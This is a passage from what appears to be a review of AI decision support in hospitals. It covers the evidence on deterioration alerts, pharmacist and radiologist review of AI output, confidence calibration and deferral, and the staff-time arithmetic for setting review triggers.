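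Together with the trial in paediatric emergency departments, these results make it unlikely that an accurate prediction is enough on its own. Yin and colleagues suggest that a prediction may not help because it doesn't change any decision, because it is unclear who has to act on it, or because it arrives after staff have recognised the problem.

CONCERN doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because mortality fell even though nobody was required to hold a meeting. Its score may have given physicians information they lacked. A model based mainly on vital signs may repeat what a physician can already see on the chart, whereas the CONCERN icon shows her that the nurses are worried. If so, the icon partly replaced a conversation between nurses and physicians, but the trial did not test this explanation.

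There is some direct evidence that nurses and physicians need help with these conversations. For *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement*, Jones, Brown and colleagues (2026) interviewed nurses and doctors about how nurses ask for help with a deteriorating patient. Most nurses reasoned carefully about whether to escalate but rarely explained their reasoning to the person they called. Asking nurses during a huddle what they think is wrong could bring out that reasoning.

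Structured conversations without AI have also produced uncertain results. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a systematic review, describes a Belgian trial with 69,656 patients. Nurses calculated a simple score from vital signs and reported concerns in a fixed order: situation, background, assessment and recommendation. Yin and colleagues pooled this trial with two other trials of organised response systems and found no clear reduction in cardiac arrests (odds ratio 0.94, 95 percent confidence interval 0.77 to 1.14).

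Extra staff may partly explain the result at Kaiser, where remote nurses looked at the alerts. New staff are unlikely to explain the Stanford result, because the huddle consisted of the patient's own nurse and physician. But the huddle did redirect their attention, perhaps away from patients with lower scores, and the study did not measure the effect on those patients.

Gallo and colleagues say they evaluated the model, the alert and the workflow as one package. Most other deployments were also evaluated this way. The table shows which of these parts' effects each type of comparison can separate.

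| Comparison | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after deployment | COMPOSER | Whether outcomes changed more than past trends would predict |
| Just below and just above a threshold | Stanford | The effect of the whole package on patients near the threshold |
| Hidden and visible alerts | The paediatric sepsis trial | The effect of showing the prediction, with the usual response |
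| Alert alone and alert plus a required huddle | None of the studies here | What the huddle adds |
| Extra nursing hours with and without alerts | None of the studies here | Whether the extra staff would have helped anyway |

Researchers could separate the effects of alerts and team huddles by randomly assigning wards to usual care, alerts alone, regular huddles without alerts, or both. Suppose that 20 percent of high-risk patients need emergency escalation under usual care, 19 percent with alerts alone, 17 percent with huddles alone and 12 percent with both. Per 100 high-risk patients, alerts alone would then prevent one escalation, huddles alone three, and both together eight. That is four more than the sum of their separate effects, presumably because the team can use the alerts to decide which patients to discuss.

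Adding extra staff as a third factor would double the number of groups to eight. A trial with 74 units, like the CONCERN trial, would then have only about nine units per group, so ordinary differences between wards could easily hide a modest effect.

A hospital with a score like Stanford's could separate the effects of the alert and the huddle at lower cost by sending the alert at 60 but requiring the huddle only at 70. An abrupt change in outcomes at 60 would then reflect the alert, and one at 70 would reflect the huddle. The hospital would need many patients near both thresholds, and the two effects would apply to patients at different levels of risk.

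*Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* is the protocol for a trial of CoMET, a display that estimates a patient's risk partly from continuous heart monitoring. The researchers randomly assigned beds to show the display or not. Yin and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias because clinicians preferentially moved patients they thought sicker into beds with the display. This was sensible for the patients, but it undid part of the randomisation.

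For predictive models on ordinary wards, Yin and colleagues estimated a combined odds ratio for death of 1.22, with an interval from 0.61 to 2.31. This range is compatible with anything from a substantial benefit to a substantial harm. The estimate does not include CONCERN, a trial that covered both ordinary wards and intensive care, so it does not refute that trial.

Kosmidis and colleagues found similarly uneven results in their review of studies of AI tools in nursing. Five of the six non-randomised evaluations had at least one controlled result that clearly favoured the tool. Only two of the four evaluations that assigned people or units to a group reported favourable results, and one of those was about teaching nurses to design simulations. The sample is small, but the difference is a reason to discount before-and-after results somewhat.

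A trial in South Korea should soon add evidence on the effect of warnings alone. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a cardiac arrest warning that four hospitals introduced in stages, without requiring staff to change how they work. Recruitment ended in March 2026, and the researchers expect to submit the first results in 2027. A mandatory huddle will look less essential if the warning reduces deaths, and there will be more reason to test the huddle separately if it doesn't.

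A hospital that buys a warning system should probably budget for responding to the warnings as well as for the software. It should also let staff call for help without a warning. Ede, Kent and colleagues (2024), in *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings*, observed staff in two English hospital organisations call for help with a patient 151 times. Half of those calls were prompted by something such as bleeding, infection or chest pain rather than by an early warning score.

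### Why a good response to alerts is not proof of good review

Clinicians who used TREWS did not confirm sepsis in 62 percent of the alerts they evaluated. That isn't enough to conclude that teams are good at catching the AI's mistakes. A clinician who receives a sepsis alert has to decide whether the patient has sepsis, so disagreeing is part of the task, whereas she can sign a drafted dose without deciding whether it is right. We also can't tell from the 62 percent figure how many of those patients did have sepsis.

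None of the alert studies identified which recommendations were wrong and counted how many the team stopped, so they don't show whether a team catches wrong recommendations. Studies of pharmacists and second readers come closer, because some of them count intercepted errors.

The alert studies also provide little evidence about false reassurance. A green icon or a score of 30 may lead a nurse to put aside a worry she would otherwise have reported. Nobody is called when the score is low, so no colleague is there to question it.

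Suppose the oncologist's hospital uses a deterioration score like Stanford's. The carboplatin patient receives his 350 mg in the afternoon, and at two in the morning his score reaches 65. The night nurse and the physician on duty meet at his bedside. The nurse reports that he has vomited three times since midnight and has a fast pulse. The physician finds him dehydrated, gives him fluids and a stronger anti-nausea drug, and orders another kidney test for the morning.

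The alert helped, since without it he might have gone several more hours without fluids and damaged his kidneys further. But the night might have gone much the same way if he had received 575 mg, because vomiting is common after either dose and blood counts usually take about three weeks to reach their lowest point. The nurse and physician would have treated his dehydration equally well, and neither would have had a reason to recalculate the dose.

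## Do pharmacists and second specialists catch what the AI or the first clinician misses?

Breast screening programmes have shown in live care that second readers catch errors the first clinician missed. There is much less evidence that colleagues catch errors an AI introduced. In the pharmacist study closest to the carboplatin draft, pharmacists with AI help found more of the serious prescribing errors but did worse at finding wrong doses.

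### A language model beside the pharmacist

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested whether a language model could help hospital pharmacists in Singapore find prescribing errors. They wrote 40 fictional cases, each with a clinical note and a prescription, and planted 91 errors adapted from those pharmacists had reported. The cases were hard, with a median of 13 drug orders per patient. A panel of experienced pharmacists and physicians judged that 29 of the errors could cause serious harm.

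Six pharmacists each reviewed one set of seven or eight cases alone and another set with access to the model's written review, with 90 minutes for each set. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the drug and the problem, proposed an acceptable action and posed no significant risk to the patient.

The pharmacists correctly identified 46 percent of the errors alone and 61 percent with the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model alone identified 51 percent in the researchers' validation. For serious errors, the model alone caught 52 percent and the pharmacists with the model caught 66 percent. That was about one and a half times the pharmacists' rate without the model, which implies they caught about 44 percent alone.

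Hospitals would hope to see the combination do better than either method alone, as it did here. But the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), which is unsurprising with six pharmacists. Among 29 serious errors, the gap between 44 and 66 percent is roughly six errors. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a later crossover study, overstates the result by citing Ong and colleagues as having shown "significantly higher" detection for the combination than for either method alone.

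The pharmacists did worse with the model in one category, wrong dosing, where their accuracy fell from 52 percent alone to 43 percent with AI help. Ong and colleagues suggest this happened because dosing rules differ between countries and hospitals, while the model had learned from general text. That may be right, but a second version of the model that could look up the hospital's own dosing guidelines and drug monographs had an overall accuracy of 49 percent, slightly lower than without them. A hospital shouldn't assume that loading its protocols into a model will fix the problem.

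The carboplatin error in the running case is a dosing error, so this category matters most here. The nine-point drop could be chance in such a small study, but it is another reason for the pharmacist to calculate the dose before opening the AI's review.

The study also differs from the running case because the pharmacist and the AI were both looking for a prescriber's planted errors. In the running case, the AI wrote the dose and the pharmacist has to catch any error in it.

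Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, and newer ones would probably find more of the errors. Pharmacists might not do better with a stronger model, though, because people check less carefully when a system seldom fails.

### Should the AI choose which prescriptions a pharmacist reads?

Ong and colleagues also describe a second arrangement for hospitals with too few pharmacists, in which the model screens all the orders and the pharmacist reviews only those it flags. They did not test this arrangement, but their figures give a rough idea of what to expect.

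Suppose the orders contain 100 serious errors and a pharmacist reviews only the orders that a model like theirs flags. The model would flag about 52 of the errors. If he confirmed every correct flag, he would stop those 52, compared with 66 if he read every chart with the model's help and 44 if he read every chart alone. The figure for flagging may be higher, because the researchers gave the model no credit when it identified the right drug but proposed the wrong remedy, and such a flag would still bring in the pharmacist. Reviewing only flagged orders would be a clear improvement for a hospital where nobody reads most charts. In a hospital whose pharmacists already read them all, it would save time but remove the only person who might notice what the model missed.

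The errors the AI missed might also be the difficult ones. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, describes a comparison in which ChatGPT answered counselling questions well but was much weaker than clinical pharmacists at recognising complex drug reactions.

A model can still help pharmacists when most of its flags are false. In the cancer study that Zitu and colleagues cite, only 15 percent of the flags were correct, but the model found about 95 percent of the drug side effects and correctly cleared about 94 percent of the encounters without one. These figures imply that roughly one encounter in 90 involved a side effect. Out of 10,000 encounters, the model would flag about 700, about 105 of them correctly, and miss five or six side effects. A pharmacist could read 700 records but not 10,000. However, that model searched notes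 for harm that had already happened, and a wrong dose in a new order may be harder to find.

In *Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization*, Rose, Clemens and colleagues (2026) propose that AI screening tools should also rank the drug problems they find, putting those that could seriously harm the patient ahead of minor informational alerts. Their framework is conceptual, so it provides no evidence that such a ranking works.

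*A multidisciplinary, AI‐supported quality improvement intervention to manage polypharmacy in aging people* (Milic, Pugliese and colleagues, 2026) describes how a clinic in Modena, Italy, tried screening followed by pharmacist review. The patients were aged 50 or over, had HIV and often took many other medicines. About a week before their appointment, 181 patients sent photographs of their medicines by WhatsApp. AI software identified the products, with 94 percent accuracy against a manual check, and compared them with the clinic's record. A decision-support program then generated alerts about interactions, unsuitable drugs, and risks to the heart and kidneys.

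Pharmacists reviewed the 98 patients who had at least one actionable alert. They wrote recommendations in the record, such as stopping or replacing a drug or changing its dose. The physician had to review them during the visit and document which ones she accepted.

Of the 98 patients, 69 had at least one major drug interaction. At the visit, 21 patients started a new medicine and 19 stopped one. The project had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of these changes would have happened anyway. We also can't tell what the alerts missed, because the pharmacists did not review the other 83 patients. Of the 98 patients, 94 took a drug linked to kidney damage, so that alone could hardly help a pharmacist decide whom to see first.

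The photographs may have been the most valuable part. They showed that 62 patients, about a third, were taking medicines that the record did not list, including anti-inflammatory painkillers. In most cases, another doctor had started or changed the medicine, or the patient had kept taking it for too long. Neither a pharmacist nor an AI could have found these medicines by reading the record more carefully.

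The carboplatin patient's case is similar. The morning after his bad night, his GFR is down to 38. The hospital's screening software checks his drug orders and raises no alert, because the kidney specialist stopped his anti-inflammatory painkiller before treatment. The pharmacist asks the nurse to photograph the contents of his bedside drawer. The drawer contains an open box of the same painkiller, which he brought from home, and he says he took two tablets in the night for his back. The oncologist explains why he must not take any more and repeats the kidney test the next day.

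### The safety net in German breast screening

Radiologists in breast screening have used disagreement as a trigger for review for years. In Germany, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, the case goes to a consensus conference, which includes at least the two readers and a head radiologist. If the suspicion persists there, the programme recalls the woman for further tests.

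*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study that added AI to this routine at 12 sites, covering 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The software, made by the German company Vara, tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5 percent it scored as highly suspicious.

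The safety net works in this order:

1. The radiologist reads the images without any mark from the AI.
2. If she calls them normal and the AI has scored them as highly suspicious, a warning appears and shows her where to look.
3. She looks again and either accepts the warning or rejects it.
4. If she accepts it, the examination counts as suspicious and goes to the consensus conference.

Radiologists using the software saw this warning 2,233 times. They accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 breast cancer diagnoses. That is one cancer for every 11 warnings, and about one in eight of all the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the second reader might have spotted some of them.

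The radiologist decides on her reading before she sees the AI's, as in a team review where people write down their views first. A dosing tool could work the same way by asking the oncologist for her own dose and showing a warning only if its figure differed, though it would still need the latest GFR.

PRAIM also provides some of the only direct evidence that people catch what an AI misses in live care. The software tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of them to a consensus conference anyway, and cancer was found in 20 of these cases. At the average reading time of 39 seconds, one radiologist would spend about 84 hours reading normal-tagged mammograms for every cancer found. About one in 400 of these conferences found a cancer, compared with one in five for the warnings that radiologists accepted.

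The normal tag doesn't seem to have stopped radiologists from raising doubts. They sent about 5 percent of the normal-tagged examinations to a conference whether or not they used the AI software. They found fewer cancers among these examinations when they used it (0.13 per 1,000, compared with 0.23 without it), but these rates are based on 20 and 25 cancers, too few to tell a real difference from chance.

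Overall, after statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women and the control group 5.7, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). Recalls did not increase. The main weakness is that radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. Some used it to read the images it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The researchers had to change their analysis to correct for this. Some of them work for Vara. The increase persisted in several alternative analyses, but a randomised trial would be more convincing.

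Some of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, so screening with AI may lead to more unnecessary treatment. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 warnings, and some of the women these warnings concerned may have had cancer. Only several years of follow-up can show whether they did.

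In PRAIM, one radiologist could dismiss a warning before anyone else saw it, which was not possible in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI read every examination as a third reader, the radiologists did not see its results, and any score above a fixed limit sent the case to the conference even if both radiologists had found nothing. For review triggers, this design is safer when the person who made the error would also judge the warning, but it creates more meetings.

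### One reader or two?

The MASAI trial in Sweden used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas in the images. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

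The main outcome was interval cancer, a cancer that appears after a clear result and before the next screening. NDTV's *AI-Supported Mammography More Effective Than Standard Screenings For Breast Cancer* reports 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the standard group, a rate 12 percent lower with AI. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent.

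*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that the 12 percent reduction was not statistically significant. The trial showed that reading with AI was no worse by this measure. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening detected, rose significantly, from 74 to 81 percent.

The rise in sensitivity is a little less impressive than it sounds, because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78 percent because screening found more. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next round, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel is more optimistic because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

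This trial is still the best evidence for triggers. Most women had one reader instead of two, and the results were at least as good, so a well-targeted second check can replace a universal one. But the trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from the triage and how much from the marks on the images. It also used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, as The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports.

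A software update can change which cases such a trigger selects, even if the rule stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5 percent. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers left to a single reader would have fallen from about 13 to 6.5 percent. The two versions hardly differed on interval cancers, and both scored more than half of them below the top score.

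Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancer and saw no sign of it in 69 percent of cases. If the same share held in Sweden, another reader could have seen only about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's standard group.

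A different kind of examination may find the others. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial of women whose mammogram was negative but whose AI score put them in the top 6.9 percent for risk. The trial randomly assigned them to have an MRI scan or not. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among the women who had the scan. Because the AI had selected both groups, the result shows what MRI adds for high-scoring women, but not whether the AI selects better than another method would.

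Checking the carboplatin draft is more like ordering an MRI than asking a second radiologist to read the same image. A second radiologist can find a missed tumour because it is often visible in the original image. The draft doesn't include the GFR of 45, so the pharmacist has to look for it elsewhere, much as the screening programme had to order another scan.

### AI at the tumour board

A tumour board is a regular meeting where specialists from several fields agree on a cancer patient's diagnosis and treatment. *AI-MDT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that brings AI into these meetings for lung cancer at a hospital in Chongqing, China. Since November 2023 the hospital has used it in 879 consultations about 811 patients.

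The AI first marks possible tumours on the scans, and radiologists confirm or correct its findings. It then combines the confirmed findings with the patient's history, pathology and genetic tests into one record, which physicians verify. After the physicians confirm the diagnosis, the AI retrieves the relevant guidelines and drafts recommendations with supporting evidence. At least five senior specialists discuss the case and decide together, and the patient's primary specialist reviews the decision.

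If the AI and the physicians disagree, the physicians' version goes forward, because the platform passes on only what a person has confirmed. The board can also depart from the drafted recommendation. Unlike in German breast screening, though, disagreement doesn't trigger a review. A radiologist can delete one of the AI's marks without consulting anyone, and the five specialists may never hear about it.

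All the specialists on the board also rely on a record that the AI compiled, so if the physician who verified the record misses an omission, the whole board lacks the same information. A simple remedy would be for one specialist to prepare the case from the original documents.

Liu and colleagues report that the platform increased the number of consultations, saved the experts' time and made better use of data. Physicians used its diagnostic recommendations 852 times and its decision support 744 times. These counts don't show whether physicians agreed with the recommendations or how often the board stopped a wrong one.

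Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, used written cases to test MedGPT Clinical Explorer, an AI system that gives a single physician the kind of options and conditions a board might raise. For 40 difficult cases, a panel of 20 chief physicians from six disciplines first wrote down what an acceptable plan had to contain. Then 250 other physicians wrote plans for some of the cases with no help, with a reference search tool or with the AI system. Their plans scored 53 out of 100 without help, 61 with the search tool and 66 with the AI.

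About three-fifths of the gain therefore came with the search tool, which drew on the same knowledge base. The AI's own plans scored 19 points higher than the plans physicians wrote with its help, because the physicians left out or changed much that the panel considered necessary. They may sometimes have had good reasons, since the score depends on how well a plan covers the panel's requirements, and a physician may omit what seems obvious. Still, the result suggests that a person who edits an AI's draft can make it worse as well as better.

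### Planted errors and live care

The studies count quite different things, and few of them measure what happened to patients.

| Work | Cases | What the researchers measured | Errors caught or patient outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues | Simulated | Planted prescribing errors found | Errors caught |
| Wang and colleagues | Written case summaries | How fully a plan met experts' requirements | Neither |
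| Milic and colleagues | Live, no comparison group | Unrecorded medicines, alerts, changes in treatment | Drug problems found |
| Eisemann and colleagues | Live, not randomised | Cancers found, recalls | Errors caught |
| Gommers and colleagues | Live, randomised | Cancers found at screening and afterwards | Early patient outcome |
| Hall, on ScreenTrustMRI | Live, randomised | Failures of early detection | Early patient outcome |
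| Liu and colleagues | Live | Consultations, time, use of the AI | Neither |

In simulated cases, researchers know how many errors the reviewers missed because they planted the errors themselves. In live care, nobody knows this at the time. PRAIM could count the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the scans the AI had tagged as normal, but not the cancers that the AI and the radiologists both missed. Some of those are later diagnosed between screenings, as interval cancers. Chemotherapy errors have no such reliable signal, because a patient whose blood counts collapse after an overdose looks much like one who reacted badly to the right dose.

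Simulated reviews are unlike ordinary work. The pharmacists in Ong's study had about 12 minutes per case and knew they were being tested. They might catch fewer errors on a busy afternoon. On the other hand, they could not speak to the patient or call the prescriber, which is how pharmacists often settle a doubt.

The live studies that measured patient outcomes were all in breast screening, and even those used a proxy for survival. Screening is also unusually well suited to a second review, because readers perform the same task hundreds of times a week and a biopsy usually shows who was right. A hospital that reviews a few AI-drafted doses a day will learn about its reviewers' mistakes much more slowly.

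A trigger that works well on past cases may not work as intended on new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI detected more cancers than the first human reader when evaluated on 115,973 past examinations from the UK's National Health Service. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that the system needed a new threshold.

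## How sensitive should a trigger be, and how is it kept useful?

A trigger should flag a case when the harm that a review is likely to prevent outweighs the staff time it takes and the delay it causes. A hospital can estimate this threshold with simple arithmetic. But the estimate soon goes out of date because the AI, the patients and the reviewers' attention all change, so someone has to keep measuring.

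### When is a review worth its cost?

Holding a review makes sense when

q × r × H > C + D

- q is the chance that the draft contains a harmful error on which staff would otherwise act.
- r is the share of such errors that the review catches.
- H is the harm that catching one error averts.
- C is the cost of the reviewers' time.
- D is the expected harm from the delay.

H, C and D must be in the same unit. Staff hours are convenient because a hospital can then ask how many hours of work it would use to prevent one harmful error. Many people will dislike that question, but anyone who sets a threshold answers it, even if unknowingly. The definition of q must also account for existing checks. If the routine pharmacy check already stops half of the harmful errors, q is half as large, and so is the benefit of adding a team.

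The rule resembles two older ones. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives a rule for when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character and leave it to a person. It should do so when the chance of an error exceeds the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error. If a review catches every error and the delay does no harm, the formula above becomes q > C ÷ H, which is Chow's rule.

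Pauker and Kassirer applied similar reasoning to treatment decisions in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). A physician who suspects a disease should do nothing if it is very unlikely and treat without testing if it is very likely. A test is worth its risks only when the probability is in between, where the result could change her decision.

A team review, like the test, has an upper limit as well as a lower one. If half of an AI's doses for dialysis patients turned out to be wrong, the hospital should switch off the drafts for those patients and have the physician calculate the doses herself, rather than send every dose to a team.

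### A thousand drafts a month

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI drafts 1,000 doses a month, 40 of them with a harmful error that nobody else would stop. A trigger flags 100 drafts for team review, including 24 of the 40. The team catches 70 percent of the errors in the drafts it reviews, or 16.8 a month. Each review takes three people 15 minutes.

| Policy | Errors caught | Staff hours | Hours per additional error caught |
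|---|---|---|---|
| Review the 100 flagged drafts | 16.8 | 75 | 4.5 |
| Review all 1,000 drafts | 28 | 750 | 60 |

Extending review from the flagged drafts to the other 900 takes 675 more hours and catches 11.2 more errors, or about 60 hours per error. The average for reviewing every draft is lower, at about 27 hours per error, because most of the errors caught are in the flagged drafts.

The formula gives the same figures. Among flagged drafts q is 0.24, so a review is worthwhile if H is above 0.75 ÷ (0.24 × 0.7), or about 4.5 staff hours. Among the others q is 16 ÷ 900, or about 0.018, so H has to be above about 60 hours.

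For chemotherapy, 60 hours of one person's time may be reasonable. An overdose can kill a patient or keep him in hospital for weeks, and many hospitals would gladly spend that long to prevent one. The time required rules out universal review of the most dangerous drugs only when delay or reviewer fatigue is also counted.

Suppose one review in 50 delays an urgent treatment long enough to do as much harm as the error would have done. D is then 0.02 × H. Reviewing an unflagged draft has an expected benefit of only about 0.012 × H, so it does more harm than good even before counting staff time. For a flagged draft the expected benefit is 0.168 × H, and the review remains worthwhile.

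A hospital can also lower C. If one pharmacist spent five minutes recalculating each of the 1,000 doses and caught 60 percent of the errors, he would stop 24 errors in 83 hours, more than the team catches in the 100 flagged cases in about the same time. Recalculation works only for errors it can reveal, but this comparison explains why the written rule for carboplatin requires a pharmacist to calculate every dose and the team to review only some of them.

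### Calibration

Software that applies the formula to individual drafts needs an estimate of q for each one. The most convenient estimate is the AI's own stated confidence, which is useful only if the AI is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated AI is 97 percent confident in each of 500 drafts, about 15 of them will be wrong.

Suppose 45 of those 500 are wrong, so the AI is right only 91 percent of the time. A hospital that values an averted error at 20 staff hours should review any draft with more than about a 5.4 percent chance of harmful error, since 0.75 ÷ (0.7 × 20) = 0.054. If it trusts the stated confidence, it will estimate the risk at 3 percent and review none of the 500, even though the true risk is 9 percent and it should review them all.

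LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, note that neural networks are systematically miscalibrated and that language models tend to be overconfident. A hospital can correct for this if it checks the models' confidence scores against its own results after every update. For example, it might treat a score of 97 percent as 91 percent.

Even well-calibrated confidence can be useless as a trigger. Because 40 of the 1,000 drafts are wrong, an AI that reported 96 percent confidence for every draft would be perfectly calibrated, but reviewers could not use its confidence to choose which drafts to check.

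### How an AI can hand a case over

The simplest way for a model to defer to people is to give no recommendation below a fixed cutoff. LaRocco and colleagues refer to an examination of four widely cited medical models in use, which found that none had any way to abstain.

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, propose software that checks each action an AI agent proposes before it is carried out. The confidence cutoff might start at 0.9, and the hospital then adjusts it for each task and unit. The cutoff is higher for irreversible actions, such as a change of medication, and lower for low-risk administrative drafts. The researchers have run the design on past records but not in live care.

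A fixed cutoff doesn't account for whether the clinician would do better than the AI. If the AI's confidence is low on a scan that radiologists also find hard, deferring takes time and may gain little. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. Their system, CoDoC, learns from past cases at which AI scores the clinician was more reliable than the AI, and defers only cases with those scores. On past British mammograms, it produced 25 percent fewer false positives than double reading at the same rate of missed cancers, with 66 percent less work for clinicians. CoDoC needs many past cases with a known right answer, which breast screening has but chemotherapy dosing mostly lacks.

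Another approach is for the system to look for more information before it calls anyone. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, describe a version of the COMPOSER sepsis system in which a language model searches the record for clinical context when the prediction is uncertain. This search substantially reduced false alarms. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, recommend sending doubtful cases from cheap models to stronger ones, and to people only if the doubt remains. Both methods save reviewers' time, but if the record is outdated, a stronger model that reads it can repeat the first model's mistake.

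After a handover, the information shown to the clinician should depend on why the AI was unsure. LaRocco and colleagues gave prescribers one scenario in which several drugs were defensible and the evidence did not favour any of them, and another in which the AI's training data included few patients like the one being treated. In the first scenario, 71 percent wanted a summary of the competing options and 15 percent wanted only the patient's data. In the second, 47 percent wanted only the data and 37 percent wanted the options. These are preferences, and nobody tested which display leads to better decisions. But an AI has little basis for ranking drugs for a patient unlike any in its training data, so showing a ranking could easily mislead the clinician.

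### Who should set the threshold?

In the same survey, 136 US clinicians gave their views on AI agents that would prescribe drugs without a clinician reviewing each prescription. Sixty-seven percent would not permit this unless the agent had a calibrated mechanism that stopped it and called a clinician when its confidence fell below a threshold.

The clinicians also compared two such agents with one that had no escalation mechanism. On a scale where 3 means equally safe, they rated the calibrated agent 3.7 and the uncalibrated one 2.1. They thus considered the uncalibrated agent less safe than one with no escalation mechanism, perhaps because people relax when they expect the agent to alert them.

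Respondents agreed less about who should choose the threshold. In total, 59.5 percent chose regulators, independent clinical boards or bodies representing several groups, but no single option had a majority. Only 5.3 percent chose the AI company.

The formula suggests a reason not to let the vendor set the sensitivity, since the vendor does not suffer the harm, H, and gains from a product that seldom interrupts. A national regulator cannot know C and D, which depend on local details such as whether a pharmacist is on duty at three in the morning. An outside body could therefore set a minimum sensitivity and let each hospital go above it. ClinGuard similarly lets hospitals tune numerical cutoffs only within declared ranges, while some requirements, such as never approving an action with unresolved uncertainty, apply everywhere.

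A hospital can't use the survey to choose a number, because it didn't include a question about one. Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues suspect that the answers lean negative. Support for autonomous prescribing was at or below 5 percent for every kind of new prescription, so many respondents who insisted on a safeguard would probably reject autonomous prescribing even with one. They might well be more favorable to an AI that drafts a dose for a physician to sign.

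### Alert fatigue

People who see many warnings that lead to nothing stop paying attention to later ones. This alert fatigue lowers r, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Reviewing all 1,000 drafts catches 28 errors only if the team is as careful with the last draft as with the first. If r fell from 70 to 42 percent, the team would do ten times the work of reviewing only the 100 flagged drafts and still catch no more errors, 16.8.

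That fall is plausible, since 96 percent of those reviews would find nothing wrong. Clinicians also have little attention to spare. BMJ Future Health (2026) calls it a fragile assumption that clinicians already at the limits of their time can also oversee algorithms.

Kim, Kung and colleagues quote override rates of 37.9 to 59.6 percent for alerts from home monitoring and decision support, and a finding that only 15 percent of alerts were clinically relevant. These figures come from studies of different systems, so they indicate the size of the problem but not the rate to expect from a particular system. Override rates are also hard to interpret because, whether a clinician dismisses or follows an alert, the decision may be right or wrong.

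Heart failure trials show that too many alerts can add work for staff without clearly helping patients. In Tele-HF, patients reported their condition by telephone every day. Over six months, the average patient generated 35 alerts that required staff to contact them, and the trial had no set procedure for responding. A nurse responsible for 100 such patients would have had about 27 alerts every working day. Readmissions and deaths did not fall significantly.

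A later trial, TIM-HF2, had physicians on duty around the clock with structured procedures and the power to change medicines. Deaths fell by 30 percent (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 50). The trials differed in many ways, so staffing may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, how a hospital responds to alerts probably matters more than where it sets the threshold.

Kim, Kung and colleagues tried to reduce the alerts instead. Their AI agent, Sentinel, looks up a patient's history before deciding whether a reading from a home device needs attention. They compared it with panels of clinicians on 467 past readings. Sentinel flagged 92 of the 104 readings that most of the panel considered urgent or an emergency, and 52 of the other 363. In total it flagged 31 percent of the readings, and the panel agreed with 64 percent of those flags. According to the paper, simple threshold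 rules flag about half of all readings as urgent.

Two physicians then independently examined the 17 cases in which Sentinel's assessment was most alarming compared with the panel's, and each agreed with Sentinel in about nine cases out of ten. Some "false alarms" may have been errors by the panel, which had worked from prepared summaries. The researchers work for the company that makes Sentinel, and the test affected no patient's care. It still illustrates that, for any trigger, the count of false alarms depends on who judges them.

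### AI Consult in Nairobi

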